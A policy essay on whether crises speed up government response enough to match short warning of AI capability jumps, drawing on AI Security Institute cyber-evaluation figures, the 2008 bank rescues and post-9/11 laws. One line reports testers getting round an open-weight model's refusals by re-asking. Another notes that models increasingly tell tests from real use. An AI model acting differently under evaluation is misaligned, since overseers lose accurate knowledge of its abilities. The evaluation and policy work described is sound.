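# Whether crises speed up government action enough to make up for short warning of AI capability jumps

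## Warning time, response time and what a crisis can shorten

Governments usually respond slowly to a new danger. Officials have to notice it, legislators have to agree on a measure, and someone may then have to make equipment or train staff before the measure does any good. In a crisis, governments have sometimes done in weeks what they had put off for years. Some people expect the same to happen with artificial intelligence (AI). They think few rules and defences need to be in place before an AI system suddenly shows a dangerous new ability, because governments will create them quickly once alarmed.

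Whether that expectation is sound depends on how much a crisis speeds up government action and how much time the world has. That time may be short. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. The most important case here is a capability jump, a sudden rise in what AI systems can do that is larger than people expected from the earlier trend. Almost by definition, a jump leaves little time between the first sign and the danger.

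### The terms

Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and either the harm itself or the point after which nobody can prevent it. If a gauge upstream shows a flood crest six days away from a river town, the town has a warning time of six days. Response time is the time from that same first sign until a measure works in practice. If the town takes a day to notice the reading, its council takes another day to order a higher levee, and raising the levee takes six more, the response time is eight days. The warning gap is the amount by which response time exceeds warning time. Here it is two days, so the flood arrives before the levee is finished.

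Compression measures how much a crisis shortens a stage of the response. It is the stage's duration in a crisis divided by its normal duration. If crews normally need twelve days to finish the levee but finish in six by working through the night, the compression is 0.5. A lower number means a larger speed-up, and 1 means no speed-up.

Measures also differ in what they require. A stop order is a government order that forbids or suspends an activity, so people can comply simply by not acting. When the council closes the riverside campsite, campers comply by not pitching their tents. A capacity-building response works only once the people, equipment, factories, software or institutions needed to carry it out exist. The levee, for example, protects nobody until it is built. Earlier preparation is drafting, research, legal powers or orders completed before the crisis. If volunteers filled the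 sandbags in spring, the levee goes up sooner in autumn, and anyone who measures the response from the gauge reading will credit the emergency with work the volunteers did months before. Histories of fast government action are prone to this mistake.

### The condition for arriving in time

Response time has four stages: recognition, decision, building and rollout. Recognition ends when people with the power to act accept that the sign is real. In the decision stage, the government chooses a measure and secures the legal authority for it, which it may have to create first. Building produces whatever the measure needs, and rollout brings it to the places where it has to work. For example, if a model can break into company networks, a testing body reports the ability and ministers believe it. The ministers then choose a remedy and look for a statute that lets them order it, which may not exist.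 Programmers write the software repairs, and hospitals and water companies install them.

A response arrives in time if

s + Σ(cᵢ × tᵢ) ≤ W

where s is the time lost before anyone recognises the crisis, tᵢ the normal length of each later stage, cᵢ its compression, and W the warning time. The term s stands apart, without a compression factor, because people do not hurry over a crisis they have not yet noticed. The sum assumes that each stage waits for the one before. A government that starts building before it has finished deciding will do better than the formula suggests, at the risk of building the wrong thing.

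The following figures are purely illustrative. The warning time is 6 months.

| Stage | Normal length (months) | Compression | Length in the crisis (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (s) | – | – | 1.0 |
| Decision | 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Building | 18 | 0.8 | 14.4 |
| Rollout | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 19.6 |

In this example, the crisis cuts deliberation from a year to about five weeks and the whole response from 37 months to 19.6. The response still fails, with a warning gap of 13.6 months. A stop order that needs only the decision takes 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 months and succeeds, and it would still succeed if officials took more than four months to recognise the danger.

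More political urgency would not get the slower measure ready in time. Even if the legislature decided instantly, the total would fall only to 18.4 months, because the building stage alone takes 14.4 months, more than twice the warning time. The stage that a crisis shortens least therefore limits how fast the government can respond, provided that stage is long to begin with. Amdahl's law describes the same limit in computing: speeding up one part of a program can't reduce the total time below what the other parts take.

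Earlier preparation changes the result much more. If the building stage is finished before the crisis, the same response takes 1 + 1.2 + 3 = 5.2 months, which leaves 0.8 months to spare. But the preparation has to be nearly complete, because at a compression of 0.8, the spare time is enough for only one of the original eighteen months of normal building work.

The inequality tests only timing. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly compare the usual interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems with the time people need to assess those changes and respond. They caution that a response slower than the change does not prove that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover the new ability, or a developer may hold a system back until the response is ready. Holding a system back lengthens W, which can help more than anything a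 government does to speed up its response.

A stop order works only while someone can still carry it out. This is a serious limitation for AI because of open-weight models, which no one can recall after release because anyone can download their parameters and run them. An order to withhold such a model has to come before its release, since even a day later it would be close to useless.

### A measured warning time

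Nobody knows the warning time (W) for most dangers, but there is a measurement for one of them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability (users can reach closed models only through the developer). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months. The institute's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

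AISI matched each leading open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technically minded novice, eight called for an expert with ten or more years of experience, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

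The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from beginning to end without help. On a range named "The Last Ones", a full attack takes 32 steps across roughly 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. That gap is the upper figure. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the tasks because there are fewer of them, and because a model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill or may be bad at long plans.

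AISI calls the lag a preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed systems can look for weaknesses and repair them before attackers get a similarly capable model without safeguards. Developers can monitor the use of a closed model and ban users, but they permanently lose both options when they release a model's weights. Safeguards trained into the model do not help much either. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. Price is no obstacle to attackers, since a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

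The estimate of 4 to 7 months is uncertain. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for best performance, so it probably underrated them slightly, and the true lag may be a little shorter. The test ranges had no active defenders, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on a well-protected company, though this matters less when comparing models. The biggest uncertainty is whether the estimate applies to newer models. It measures how long open-weight developers took to match the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026, which came before the jump that AISI observed in April 2026 with two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI explicitly declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump as quickly.

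Later evidence suggests that the lag did not lengthen much. At the end of September, five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's next open-weight model could also build complete cyber exploits on its own. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a stake in how dangerous open release appears, and its finding is of similar ability, a looser standard than equal scores. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a similar estimate from outside Anthropic, placing GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on an index of cyber ability kept by the research group Epoch AI.

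The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. A joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also put Kimi K3, a Chinese model then about to become open-weight, significantly below the newest closed models. These findings sound more reassuring, but both are compatible with a lag of a few months, because an open-weight model can be well behind today's best models and still match the best of last winter. For the warning time of a danger that emerged last winter, only the comparison with last winter's models matters.

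When the warning time ends is also debatable, because the lag is measured to the point when a capability becomes freely available, not when it causes harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, links the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise to "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. After an open-weight release, there may still be useful time to limit damage, for example by repairing software, but it is too late for measures that depend on keeping the model out of circulation. Theft or misuse of a closed model could also bring the harm forward.

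In the illustrative response above, the version with all its building done in advance took 5.2 months. It would always have arrived in time under the older lag of 6 to 10 months, but it may not now that the lag has narrowed to 4 to 7 months.

Other dangers may give more warning or less, and AISI warns against assuming that findings about cyber abilities apply to others. On a general index of capability, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Job losses might give governments much more time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats displacement and wage effects as signals that governments can watch and respond to step by step if disruption unfolds over years, but they would not have that time if AI automated a broad range of mental work at once. Warning time can also shrink when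 no one breaks an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development while computing power continues to grow. The time that the follower would need to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. A leader that needs nine months to respond would therefore have enough time at the start, but no longer have enough by the end of the first year.

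### The length of lawmaking

Ordinary legislation takes too long to fit into windows of this size. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, states that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. A law that took two years would take three to six times as long as the lags AISI measured. That time includes implementation, which is mostly building and rollout in the terms used here, so an emergency vote shortens only part of the total.

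The systems that a law addresses change while the law is being made. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, models at the end of the twelve-month decision in the example would handle tasks nearly six times as long as models at the start. By December 2026, two closed models tested with their cyber safeguards off had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, a better-secured network with no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Governments were still responding to the April jump when this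 new ability appeared.

Bengio and colleagues give an example of a rule overtaken in this way. Some regulations apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computing power when the model answers, so a capable system may fall under the threshold. A law written in a hurry can have the same flaw, and people will have had less time to notice it.

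Their survey also bears on s, the term that an emergency cannot shorten. Evidence about AI risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. In that case, the first usable sign comes late, and the warning time is shorter than the lag between models suggests.

Some researchers conclude that governments should do the slow work beforehand. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which considers AI progress far faster than today's, recommends faster institutions and up-to-date emergency plans for several extreme scenarios. But nobody knows which emergency to prepare for. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes starting with the abilities a government would need across many possible crises, since specifying these is easier than ranking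 the risks. Governments have begun preparing, with safety institutes, compulsory incident reports and response plans. However, the same paper found no existing resource that systematically matches a wide range of plausible AI scenarios to the response capability each would require.

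## The bank rescues of 2008

On September 20, 2008, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft law. Twenty-three days later, the heads of nine large banks signed agreements to take $125 billion of public money. The crisis also led to a mortgage relief programme that had permanently changed only 1,711 loans almost a year after the panic began, and to a trading ban that regulators did not finish writing until December 2013. Because these measures all responded to the same crisis, comparing their dates helps show which parts of the response it sped up.

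### From a memo to nine signatures

American house prices had begun to fall, and securities built from risky mortgages had lost much of their value. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of funding, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) helped a rival buy it. Two Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, then wrote a memo on what the government could do if the crisis got worse. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, recalls more than a dozen drafts between March and April. The memo gave four options: buy bad mortgage assets from the banks, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into government-backed loans. It envisaged a $500 billion fund. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, Swagel and Kashkari showed the plan to the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, in April. They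 called it "Break the Glass", after the fire alarm used only in an emergency.

The Treasury did not ask Congress for the fund. The economy was still growing, and Swagel could not imagine Congress approving it until Paulson and Bernanke could testify that the financial system was about to collapse, and by then it might be too late. In *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), three other Treasury officials of the period, add a second worry, that if Congress refused a request for emergency powers, the refusal itself might start the collapse.

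The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15. The next day the Fed lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Savers treat money market funds as almost as safe as cash, but that same day a large one fell below its standard price of a dollar a share. Investors pulled money out of similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed them on September 19. The draft law followed a day later and provided for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. On September 29 the House of Representatives rejected a longer, negotiated version by 228 votes to 205. Share prices fell almost 9 percent that day, erasing more than $1 trillion in market value. On October 3 the House passed an amended bill by 263 to 171, and President George W. Bush signed it the same day. The law, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

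By then the Treasury was shifting from buying assets to buying bank shares. Its staff started on October 9 with little more than an outline and wrote the terms in four days. On October 13 the chief executives of the nine banks met Paulson, Bernanke and other officials at 3 p.m., and all had signed by 6:25 p.m., according to *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), an audit by the programme's special inspector general, SIGTARP. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo each received $25 billion and Bank of America $15 billion. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch each received $10 billion, Bank of New York Mellon $3 billion and State Street $2 billion.

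The response took 28 days from Lehman's failure, but seven months from the collapse of Bear Stearns in March, when the Treasury had seen enough to start planning. For six of those months, officials had a list of remedies but no power to use the main ones. Meanwhile, unemployment rose from 4.9 percent in January to 7.2 percent in December, though the slump had several causes and an earlier rescue would not have prevented all of it.

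The money seemed to calm the banks. The extra interest on one-month loans between banks, one measure of their fear of lending to each other, peaked at about 3.4 percentage points on October 13 and later fell to about 1, still twice its level before Lehman failed. The drop can't be credited to the share purchases alone, because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, began guaranteeing new bank debt on October 14. The first payment also wasn't enough for Citigroup, which needed another $20 billion in November, or for Bank of America, which needed another $20 billion in January.

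### Why the money moved quickly

Buying shares requires building almost nothing. Once Congress had authorised the money, the Treasury needed a contract, a signature and a bank transfer, and it could use the same contract for every bank.

The rescue needed very few signatures at first because the first nine banks held between half and three-quarters of US banking assets, depending on the measure. Jester and colleagues write that the Treasury could not serve every bank at once, so it started with the biggest. Most of the money went out in the first afternoon's deals. The other banks had to apply through their regulators, and the Treasury had to set up an office to handle the applications, so most waited months. By late January 2009 the Treasury had invested $194.2 billion in 317 institutions, and the number of institutions eventually reached 707.

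Some of the fastest measures needed no new law. The Fed already had the power to lend to a firm like AIG against collateral, so it could act within a day. The FDIC used an existing exception for risks to the whole financial system to guarantee bank debt. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, temporarily banned short selling of financial shares, a way of betting that their price will fall, in the same week that Lehman failed. Treasury economists doubted that the ban helped.

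Where the law had a gap, the government had to wait. Swagel (2015), in *Legal, Political, and Institutional Constraints on the Financial Crisis Policy Response*, points to two: officials could not put public capital into the banking system, and they had no way to wind up a large financial firm that was not an ordinary bank. Paulson and Bernanke said afterwards that they had no lawful way to rescue Lehman, since the Fed could lend only against adequate collateral. (Critics have disputed this, and Swagel concedes that a loan against Lehman's remaining assets might have bought time for a more orderly failure.)

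A crisis could close such gaps quickly. In autumn 2006 Paulson had failed to persuade Congress to give more powers to the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed much of the mortgage market. When both companies came under pressure in July 2008, he asked for those powers and more on July 13, and they became law on July 30. The government used them to take over both companies on September 7.

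The spring memo also helped, but it shortened little beyond the start of the decision stage. Officials did not have to invent options after Lehman failed, and Swagel describes their choices as the familiar ones from March and April. They still needed a vote in Congress, and they still had to write the share contracts in October.

### The British plan of October 8

Britain acted on a similar timetable. Its Treasury announced a rescue on October 8, five days before the meeting in Washington. HM Treasury's *Financial support to the banking industry* (2008) offered new capital to banks and building societies, at least £200 billion of short-term liquidity, and a guarantee for bank debt. The government made £50 billion of capital available and put £37 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and what became Lloyds Banking Group.

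British officials also had a head start, which the National Audit Office's *Maintaining financial stability across the United Kingdom's banking system* (2009) traces to the run on the bank Northern Rock in September 2007. The authorities had known since 2005 that the law would not be adequate in a banking crisis, but Parliament didn't pass a new one until February 2008, five months after the run. By March they had a list of seven steps for a bank in trouble, including relaxing its capital rules, injecting capital and taking it into public ownership. They began preparing a plan for the whole banking system in the last week of September, about two weeks before it was announced.

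Despite all this preparation, officials who were watching the banks closely had only days of warning about RBS, one of the largest. At the start of October, internal Treasury papers described the bank's capital position as reasonably strong, though they noted its growing dependence on short-term borrowing. Less than a week later, RBS could no longer raise the funds it needed, and from October 7 the Bank of England was lending to it in secret.

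### Why the Treasury changed its plan

Paulson had planned to buy mortgage assets. He disliked state ownership of banks and feared that talk of it would frighten investors, who had just seen the government take rights to about 80 percent of AIG. He also expected the mere announcement of a large buyer to raise the price of the assets, which would strengthen the banks that held them.

The Treasury planned to buy mortgage securities through reverse auctions, in which banks compete to sell at the lowest price, but this was hard to carry out. There were more than 20,000 mortgage securities, each with its own pool of loans. Advisers told the Treasury that it probably could not run even test auctions, for a few hundred million dollars, before December. Swagel estimates that the auctions would then have grown to perhaps $5 billion or $10 billion a month, so spending the money could have taken two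 years or more. Buying shares in banks was quicker. It could also support more lending: according to Jester and colleagues, a dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on assets bought only a dollar's worth.

Congress had made the auctions harder still. It required the Treasury to take warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) in each firm that sold assets. Bids then depended partly on the value of the seller's shares, which made offers for the same security hard to compare. Another clause stopped the Treasury from paying more for a security than its seller had paid. Legislators wanted to prevent profiteering, but the clause also discouraged investors from buying bad assets from the banks before the programme opened. With more time, someone might have caught these problems before the vote.

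Swagel says the Treasury did not initially ask for bank shares because House Republicans would have rejected a bill that looked like nationalisation, and Democrats would not have passed it alone. No one can test this claim, and Swagel was defending a former employer. But if it is right, the plan that could get through Congress was the one that took longest to carry out.

The programme survived because the law was broadly worded. Besides mortgage assets, the final act let the Treasury buy any other financial instrument if the secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, judged this necessary for financial stability. Jester and colleagues had doubted the plan to buy mortgage assets and wanted that breadth. Without it, the Treasury would probably have had to return to Congress during the worst week of the panic. Legislators acting in haste are likely to choose the wrong remedy. Broad powers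 let officials correct the mistake, but also let them do things that legislators did not think they were voting for.

The Treasury lost trust by switching from buying troubled assets to buying bank shares. Paulson publicly dropped the asset purchases on November 12, and by then officials doubted that Congress would release the second half of the $700 billion. In April 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which Congress had created to watch the programme, was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was. In August the panel thought it likely that most of the troubled assets were still on the banks' books. British officials had considered the same two remedies in September 2008 and preferred to buy shares, because they expected asset purchases to be more complex and slower.

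### Mortgage relief and the Volcker rule

The government launched its main programme for homeowners, the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP), in spring 2009. It aimed to help 3 to 4 million households keep their homes by lowering their monthly payments. Swagel describes its central subsidy as a refinement of a Treasury proposal from October 2007, so this measure also drew on an existing plan.

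The number of permanent modifications under HAMP grew slowly. In October 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel counted 1,711 as of September 1, with another 362,348 borrowers in trials. U.S. Treasury figures put the permanent total at about 67,000 in December 2009 and 580,000 a year later. In December 2010 the panel estimated that the programme would prevent 700,000 to 800,000 foreclosures, while it expected 8 to 13 million foreclosures by 2012. Inman (2010), a property news service, reported that the panel also expected the Treasury to spend only about $4 billion of the $30 billion set aside.

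HAMP grew well beyond that forecast. By the end of 2017, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Making Home Affordable*, 1,735,141 homeowners had started permanent modifications, though 648,037 of them later lost theirs. Even the larger figure is far below 3 million. In 2011, the White House argued that HAMP had "jump-started" other relief, bringing the total since April 2009 to more than 4 million modified mortgages, HuffPost reported. Only 817,000 of those came from HAMP, and it is hard to know how many of the others would have happened without it.

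HAMP needed far more work than the bank programme. Servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments, had to examine each household's finances and change each loan separately, and some could handle more requests than others. A homeowner with a second mortgage might also need another lender's consent. The Treasury tried to save time by letting servicers start trials before checking the borrower's income. This sped up the trials, but servicers still had to check incomes later, and they eventually cancelled about 800,000 of the 2.5 million trials.

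The late start was partly a choice, however. The October 2008 law had given the Treasury money and authority for mortgage relief, but Paulson's team reserved the money for the banks. Congress had also been reluctant to help borrowers whom many voters considered irresponsible. If homeowners had received the same priority as the banks, relief would have begun sooner, though servicers would still have needed many months to work through the loans.

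New rules for the banks took the longest. President Barack Obama's administration published its plan for financial reform in June 2009, and Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act 13 months later, on July 21, 2010. The TARP law took 13 days, a compression of about 0.03 if Dodd-Frank is treated as the normal case. This comparison overstates how much the crisis sped up government action, because TARP mainly authorised spending while Dodd-Frank reorganised the regulation of an industry.

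Even then, much of Dodd-Frank had no practical effect until regulators wrote detailed rules. One part, the Volcker rule, bars banks from trading for their own profit and limits their stakes in hedge funds. Congress's timetable called for final rules by October 2011, but regulators published only a proposal that month. Five agencies adopted the final rule on December 10, 2013, and banks had until July 21, 2015 to comply with its main provisions.

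The Volcker rule and the order against short selling are both bans, but trading for a bank's own profit is harder to recognise than a short sale. A bank may buy the same bond as a bet, as inventory to sell to customers, or as protection against a loss elsewhere, and the law still allowed the last two. Regulators had to write tests to tell these purposes apart, and banks had to build systems to apply the tests. The panic was also over by then, and the banks were lobbying hard, so the dates are not evidence of how fast the agencies could have worked in an emergency.

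| Measure | Date | Time after Lehman's failure | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed loan to AIG | September 16, 2008 | 1 day | An existing power and one borrower |
| Guarantee for money market funds | September 19, 2008 | 4 days | An existing Treasury emergency fund |
| Agreements with nine banks | October 13, 2008 | 28 days | A new law and a standard contract |
| Capital in 317 banks | January 27, 2009 | 4½ months | Applications and a new office |
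| First 67,000 permanent HAMP modifications | December 2009 | 15 months | Work on each loan by servicers |
| Final Volcker rule | December 10, 2013 | 5 years 3 months | A joint text from five agencies |
| Main compliance date for the Volcker rule | July 21, 2015 | 6 years 10 months | New systems inside the banks |

### Oversight and fairness

The Treasury's three-page draft would have barred any court or agency from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress removed that clause and added the special inspector general, the oversight panel and a role for the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency. Almost everything the public later learned about how officials had treated the banks came from oversight that Congress added during those 13 days. Swagel, who found the drafting frustrating, admits that it was a mistake to send such a sparse proposal.

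SIGTARP's most serious criticism was that Paulson and Bernanke publicly described the nine banks as healthy when officials had serious concerns about several of them. Merrill Lynch had lost money for several quarters, and Paulson told the auditors he had worried at the time that one of the nine might fail. He also knew of no independent assessment of the banks' condition. Bernanke replied that singling out weak banks could have started a panic, so officials had to treat all nine alike. The risk of panic was a good reason to say nothing about individual banks but a weaker reason to call them all healthy, especially as two of them soon needed more money.

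The auditors also found pressure on banks to accept a deal that was legally voluntary. Swagel stresses, as do Jester and colleagues, that the government had no power to make a sound bank accept capital. But talking points drafted for Paulson included the warning, for any reluctant executive, that "your regulator will require it anyway". Smaller banks went through a formal review before receiving anything, whereas a Treasury committee ratified the investments in the largest banks ten days after those banks had signed. The inspector general's office (SIGTARP) complained in *The Legacy of TARP's Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2018) that the Treasury paid far less attention to the smaller banks' needs once the largest had left the programme.

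Critics also objected to the price. The banks paid the Treasury a dividend of 5 percent for the first five years and could keep paying their own shareholders. Warren Buffett had got better terms from Goldman Sachs a few weeks earlier, and Swagel accepts that by this standard the Treasury overpaid. The officials argue that they could not force banks to join, so they had to make an offer that even strong banks would accept at once.

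Jester and colleagues also point out that the government committed $250 billion to the bank programmes and had received $275 billion by 2018, and that eight of the first nine recipients had repaid by December 2009. The heavy losses that some had predicted did not happen. The terms may still have been unfair to taxpayers, who carried a risk in October 2008 that private investors would have charged more to take.

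In Britain, the Treasury acted quickly and secretly, bypassing Parliament. From October 13 it promised to cover losses on up to £18 billion of the Bank of England's emergency loans to RBS and HBOS, a mortgage lender that Lloyds was taking over. Ministers would normally have told Parliament beforehand, or at least informed two committee chairs in confidence. The Treasury did neither because it judged the matter too sensitive. In a December 2009 report, the National Audit Office recorded the breach of procedure but called the support for the banks justified.

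## Laws and airport screening after September 11

On October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 terrorist attacks, President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers to watch, search and trace suspects. Investigators could use most of the new surveillance powers immediately. The attacks also led Congress to create a federal agency to screen air travellers and their bags, and later to set national standards for driving licences, which officials began enforcing at airports only in May 2025. Together, these two measures needed tens of thousands of recruits, thousands of machines and new record systems in every state.

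### Forty-five days in Congress

The morning after the attacks, Assistant Attorney General Viet Dinh gathered about half a dozen Justice Department lawyers and policy advisers to list the legal limits that hindered investigators. People in the department and the FBI had complained about some of these limits for years, O'Harrow recounts in *No Place to Hide*. On September 13 the Senate took only minutes to pass the Combating Terrorism Act, which extended to email the rules for tracing telephone calls. The FBI had sought such powers under President Bill Clinton.

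Attorney General John Ashcroft called on Congress to pass the Justice Department's full plan within a week. On September 19 his team brought a forty-page proposal to the Capitol, where Patrick Leahy, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had a 165-page draft. Both drafts updated the tracing rules for the internet and strengthened the laws on wiretaps and money laundering, but Ashcroft also wanted to detain foreign suspects indefinitely. Leahy thought he had a deal by October 1. Ashcroft withdrew from it the next day and complained in public about the slow pace.

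The Senate passed its bill by 96 votes to 1 on October 11, and the House passed a similar one the next day. By October 17, the House had closed because of an anthrax letter sent to the Senate majority leader, and staff were lining up for nasal swabs. The House approved the final text on October 24, and the Senate approved it the next day.

To save time, congressional leaders skipped the usual committee stage in the Senate and the conference that normally reconciles the two chambers' bills. Skipping the conference may have slowed the bill instead. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001), Leahy argued that a conference would have produced a final bill a week earlier, because the informal talks that replaced it had no structure.

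After the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, Congress took just over a year to pass an anti-terrorism law. Measured against that, the compression in 2001 was about 0.12. But the 1995 bombing was also a crisis, so this figure reflects how much two emergencies can differ rather than how much faster Congress works in an emergency than in ordinary times.

### What Congress had already drafted

Many of the law's provisions had been proposed years earlier. In May 1995 Senator Joseph Lieberman offered an amendment that would have let investigators use emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases and would have defined domestic terrorism. The Senate shelved it in a largely party-line vote, and Ashcroft, then a senator, voted with the majority. The 2001 law contains a very similar definition of domestic terrorism. Leahy traced two other sections, one on computer hacking and one on biological weapons, to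 bills from the previous Congress.

The surveillance provisions had a more recent source. In early 2000 the White House asked its privacy counsellor, Peter Swire, to lead a group of 15 agencies in updating surveillance law for the internet. Their bill reached the Senate that summer. According to *Testimony of Professor Peter P. Swire* (Swire, 2005), the bill contained roughly a third to a half of the surveillance powers that Congress later added in the PATRIOT Act's main surveillance chapter. It also contained new privacy protections, such as giving email the same protection against wiretaps as telephone calls. A House committee thought the bill still protected privacy too little and almost unanimously approved a more protective one, but Congress ran out of time to pass it.

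The group had also discussed two ideas and left them out. One, dating from 1999, would let police monitor an intruder inside a computer system if the system's owner agreed. The other would make stored voice messages easier to obtain. Both became law in 2001, but the stronger wiretap protection for email did not. The earlier drafting saved Congress time, but Congress adopted the powers from those drafts without some of the safeguards.

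| Provision in the 2001 law | Earlier version | Earlier outcome | Time until enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of domestic terrorism | Lieberman amendment, May 1995 | Senate shelved it | 6 years 5 months |
| Measures against foreign banks (section 311) | House bill, September 1999 | Blocked in the Senate | 25 months |
| Monitoring of computer intruders (section 217) | Justice Department idea, 1999 | White House left it out of its 2000 bill | About 2 years |
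| Access to stored voice messages (section 209) | White House discussions, 2000 | White House left it out of its 2000 bill | 1 to 2 years |

Other parts were new. Leahy thought the most serious was a power to share information from criminal investigations, including secret grand jury evidence, with intelligence agencies. The power covered "foreign intelligence" in a broad sense, which could include information about an American's lawful dealings with a foreign country.

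Section 311 has the best-documented history. It lets the Treasury act against a foreign bank or country it considers a serious money laundering risk. The Treasury can require American banks to keep extra records or identify the people behind an account. It can also bar them from holding accounts for the foreign bank, which cuts that bank off from much of the dollar system.

In August 1999 Americans learned that investigators were examining billions of dollars of suspicious money that passed through the Bank of New York. The House banking committee's chairman and its senior Democrat introduced a bill the next month. The House Committee on Banking and Financial Services' *International Counter-Money Laundering and Foreign Anticorruption Act of 2000* (2000) describes three hearings and a long list of revisions to the successor bill. One revision required the Treasury to weigh the cost to American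 banks, and another required it to notify Congress within ten days of using the power the bill gave it. The committee approved the bill by 31 votes to 1 in June 2000. Phil Gramm, then chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, killed it that year, according to a news report reposted by Global Policy Forum. Section 311 of the October 2001 bill, as printed in the Congressional Record (2001), has exactly the same heading as the 2000 version.

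Section 311 became law 45 days after the attacks but about 25 months after the first bill, a period roughly 17 times as long. The longer figure overstates the work involved, because the text sat unused for more than a year. But the committee had spent about nine months on drafting, hearings and revision, and nobody had to repeat that work in 2001.

The attacks helped the money laundering legislation mainly by weakening the opposition to it. The bankers' association told the Los Angeles Times that it had no concerns about the legislation (*Congress Poised to OK Money Laundering Bill*). Gramm had also lost his chairmanship when the Democrats took control of the Senate in June, for reasons unrelated to terrorism. Even so, the House left strong money laundering provisions out of its bill on October 12 and accepted them only in the final talks. The Treasury first used section 311 in December 2002,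 against Ukraine and the Pacific island of Nauru, whose banks the House committee had singled out two years earlier.

### A year to hire the screeners

Controllers cleared American airspace on September 11 by ordering aircraft to land, but making flights safer required building a new screening system. Before the attacks, private companies working for the airlines screened passengers. On November 19, 2001, President Bush signed a law that gave the job to a new Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The agency had one year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport and until December 31, 2002, to screen all checked bags for explosives.

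The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had 13 employees in late January 2002, according to its *TSA Meeting December 31 Deadline for Screening All Checked Baggage* (2002). GAO (2002), the audit agency of Congress, reported that the TSA needed 33,000 passenger screeners but had hired only 2,475 by July 13. Another 4,000 had accepted offers. Government Executive's *Transportation agency may miss security deadlines* (2002) reported that the TSA would have to hire about 7,600 a month until November and was struggling to find people in large cities such as New York.

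GAO's *Aviation Security* confirmed that the TSA met the November deadline, though some airports remained short of staff. By September 2003, the TSA had deployed more than 50,000 screeners at over 440 airports, according to GAO.

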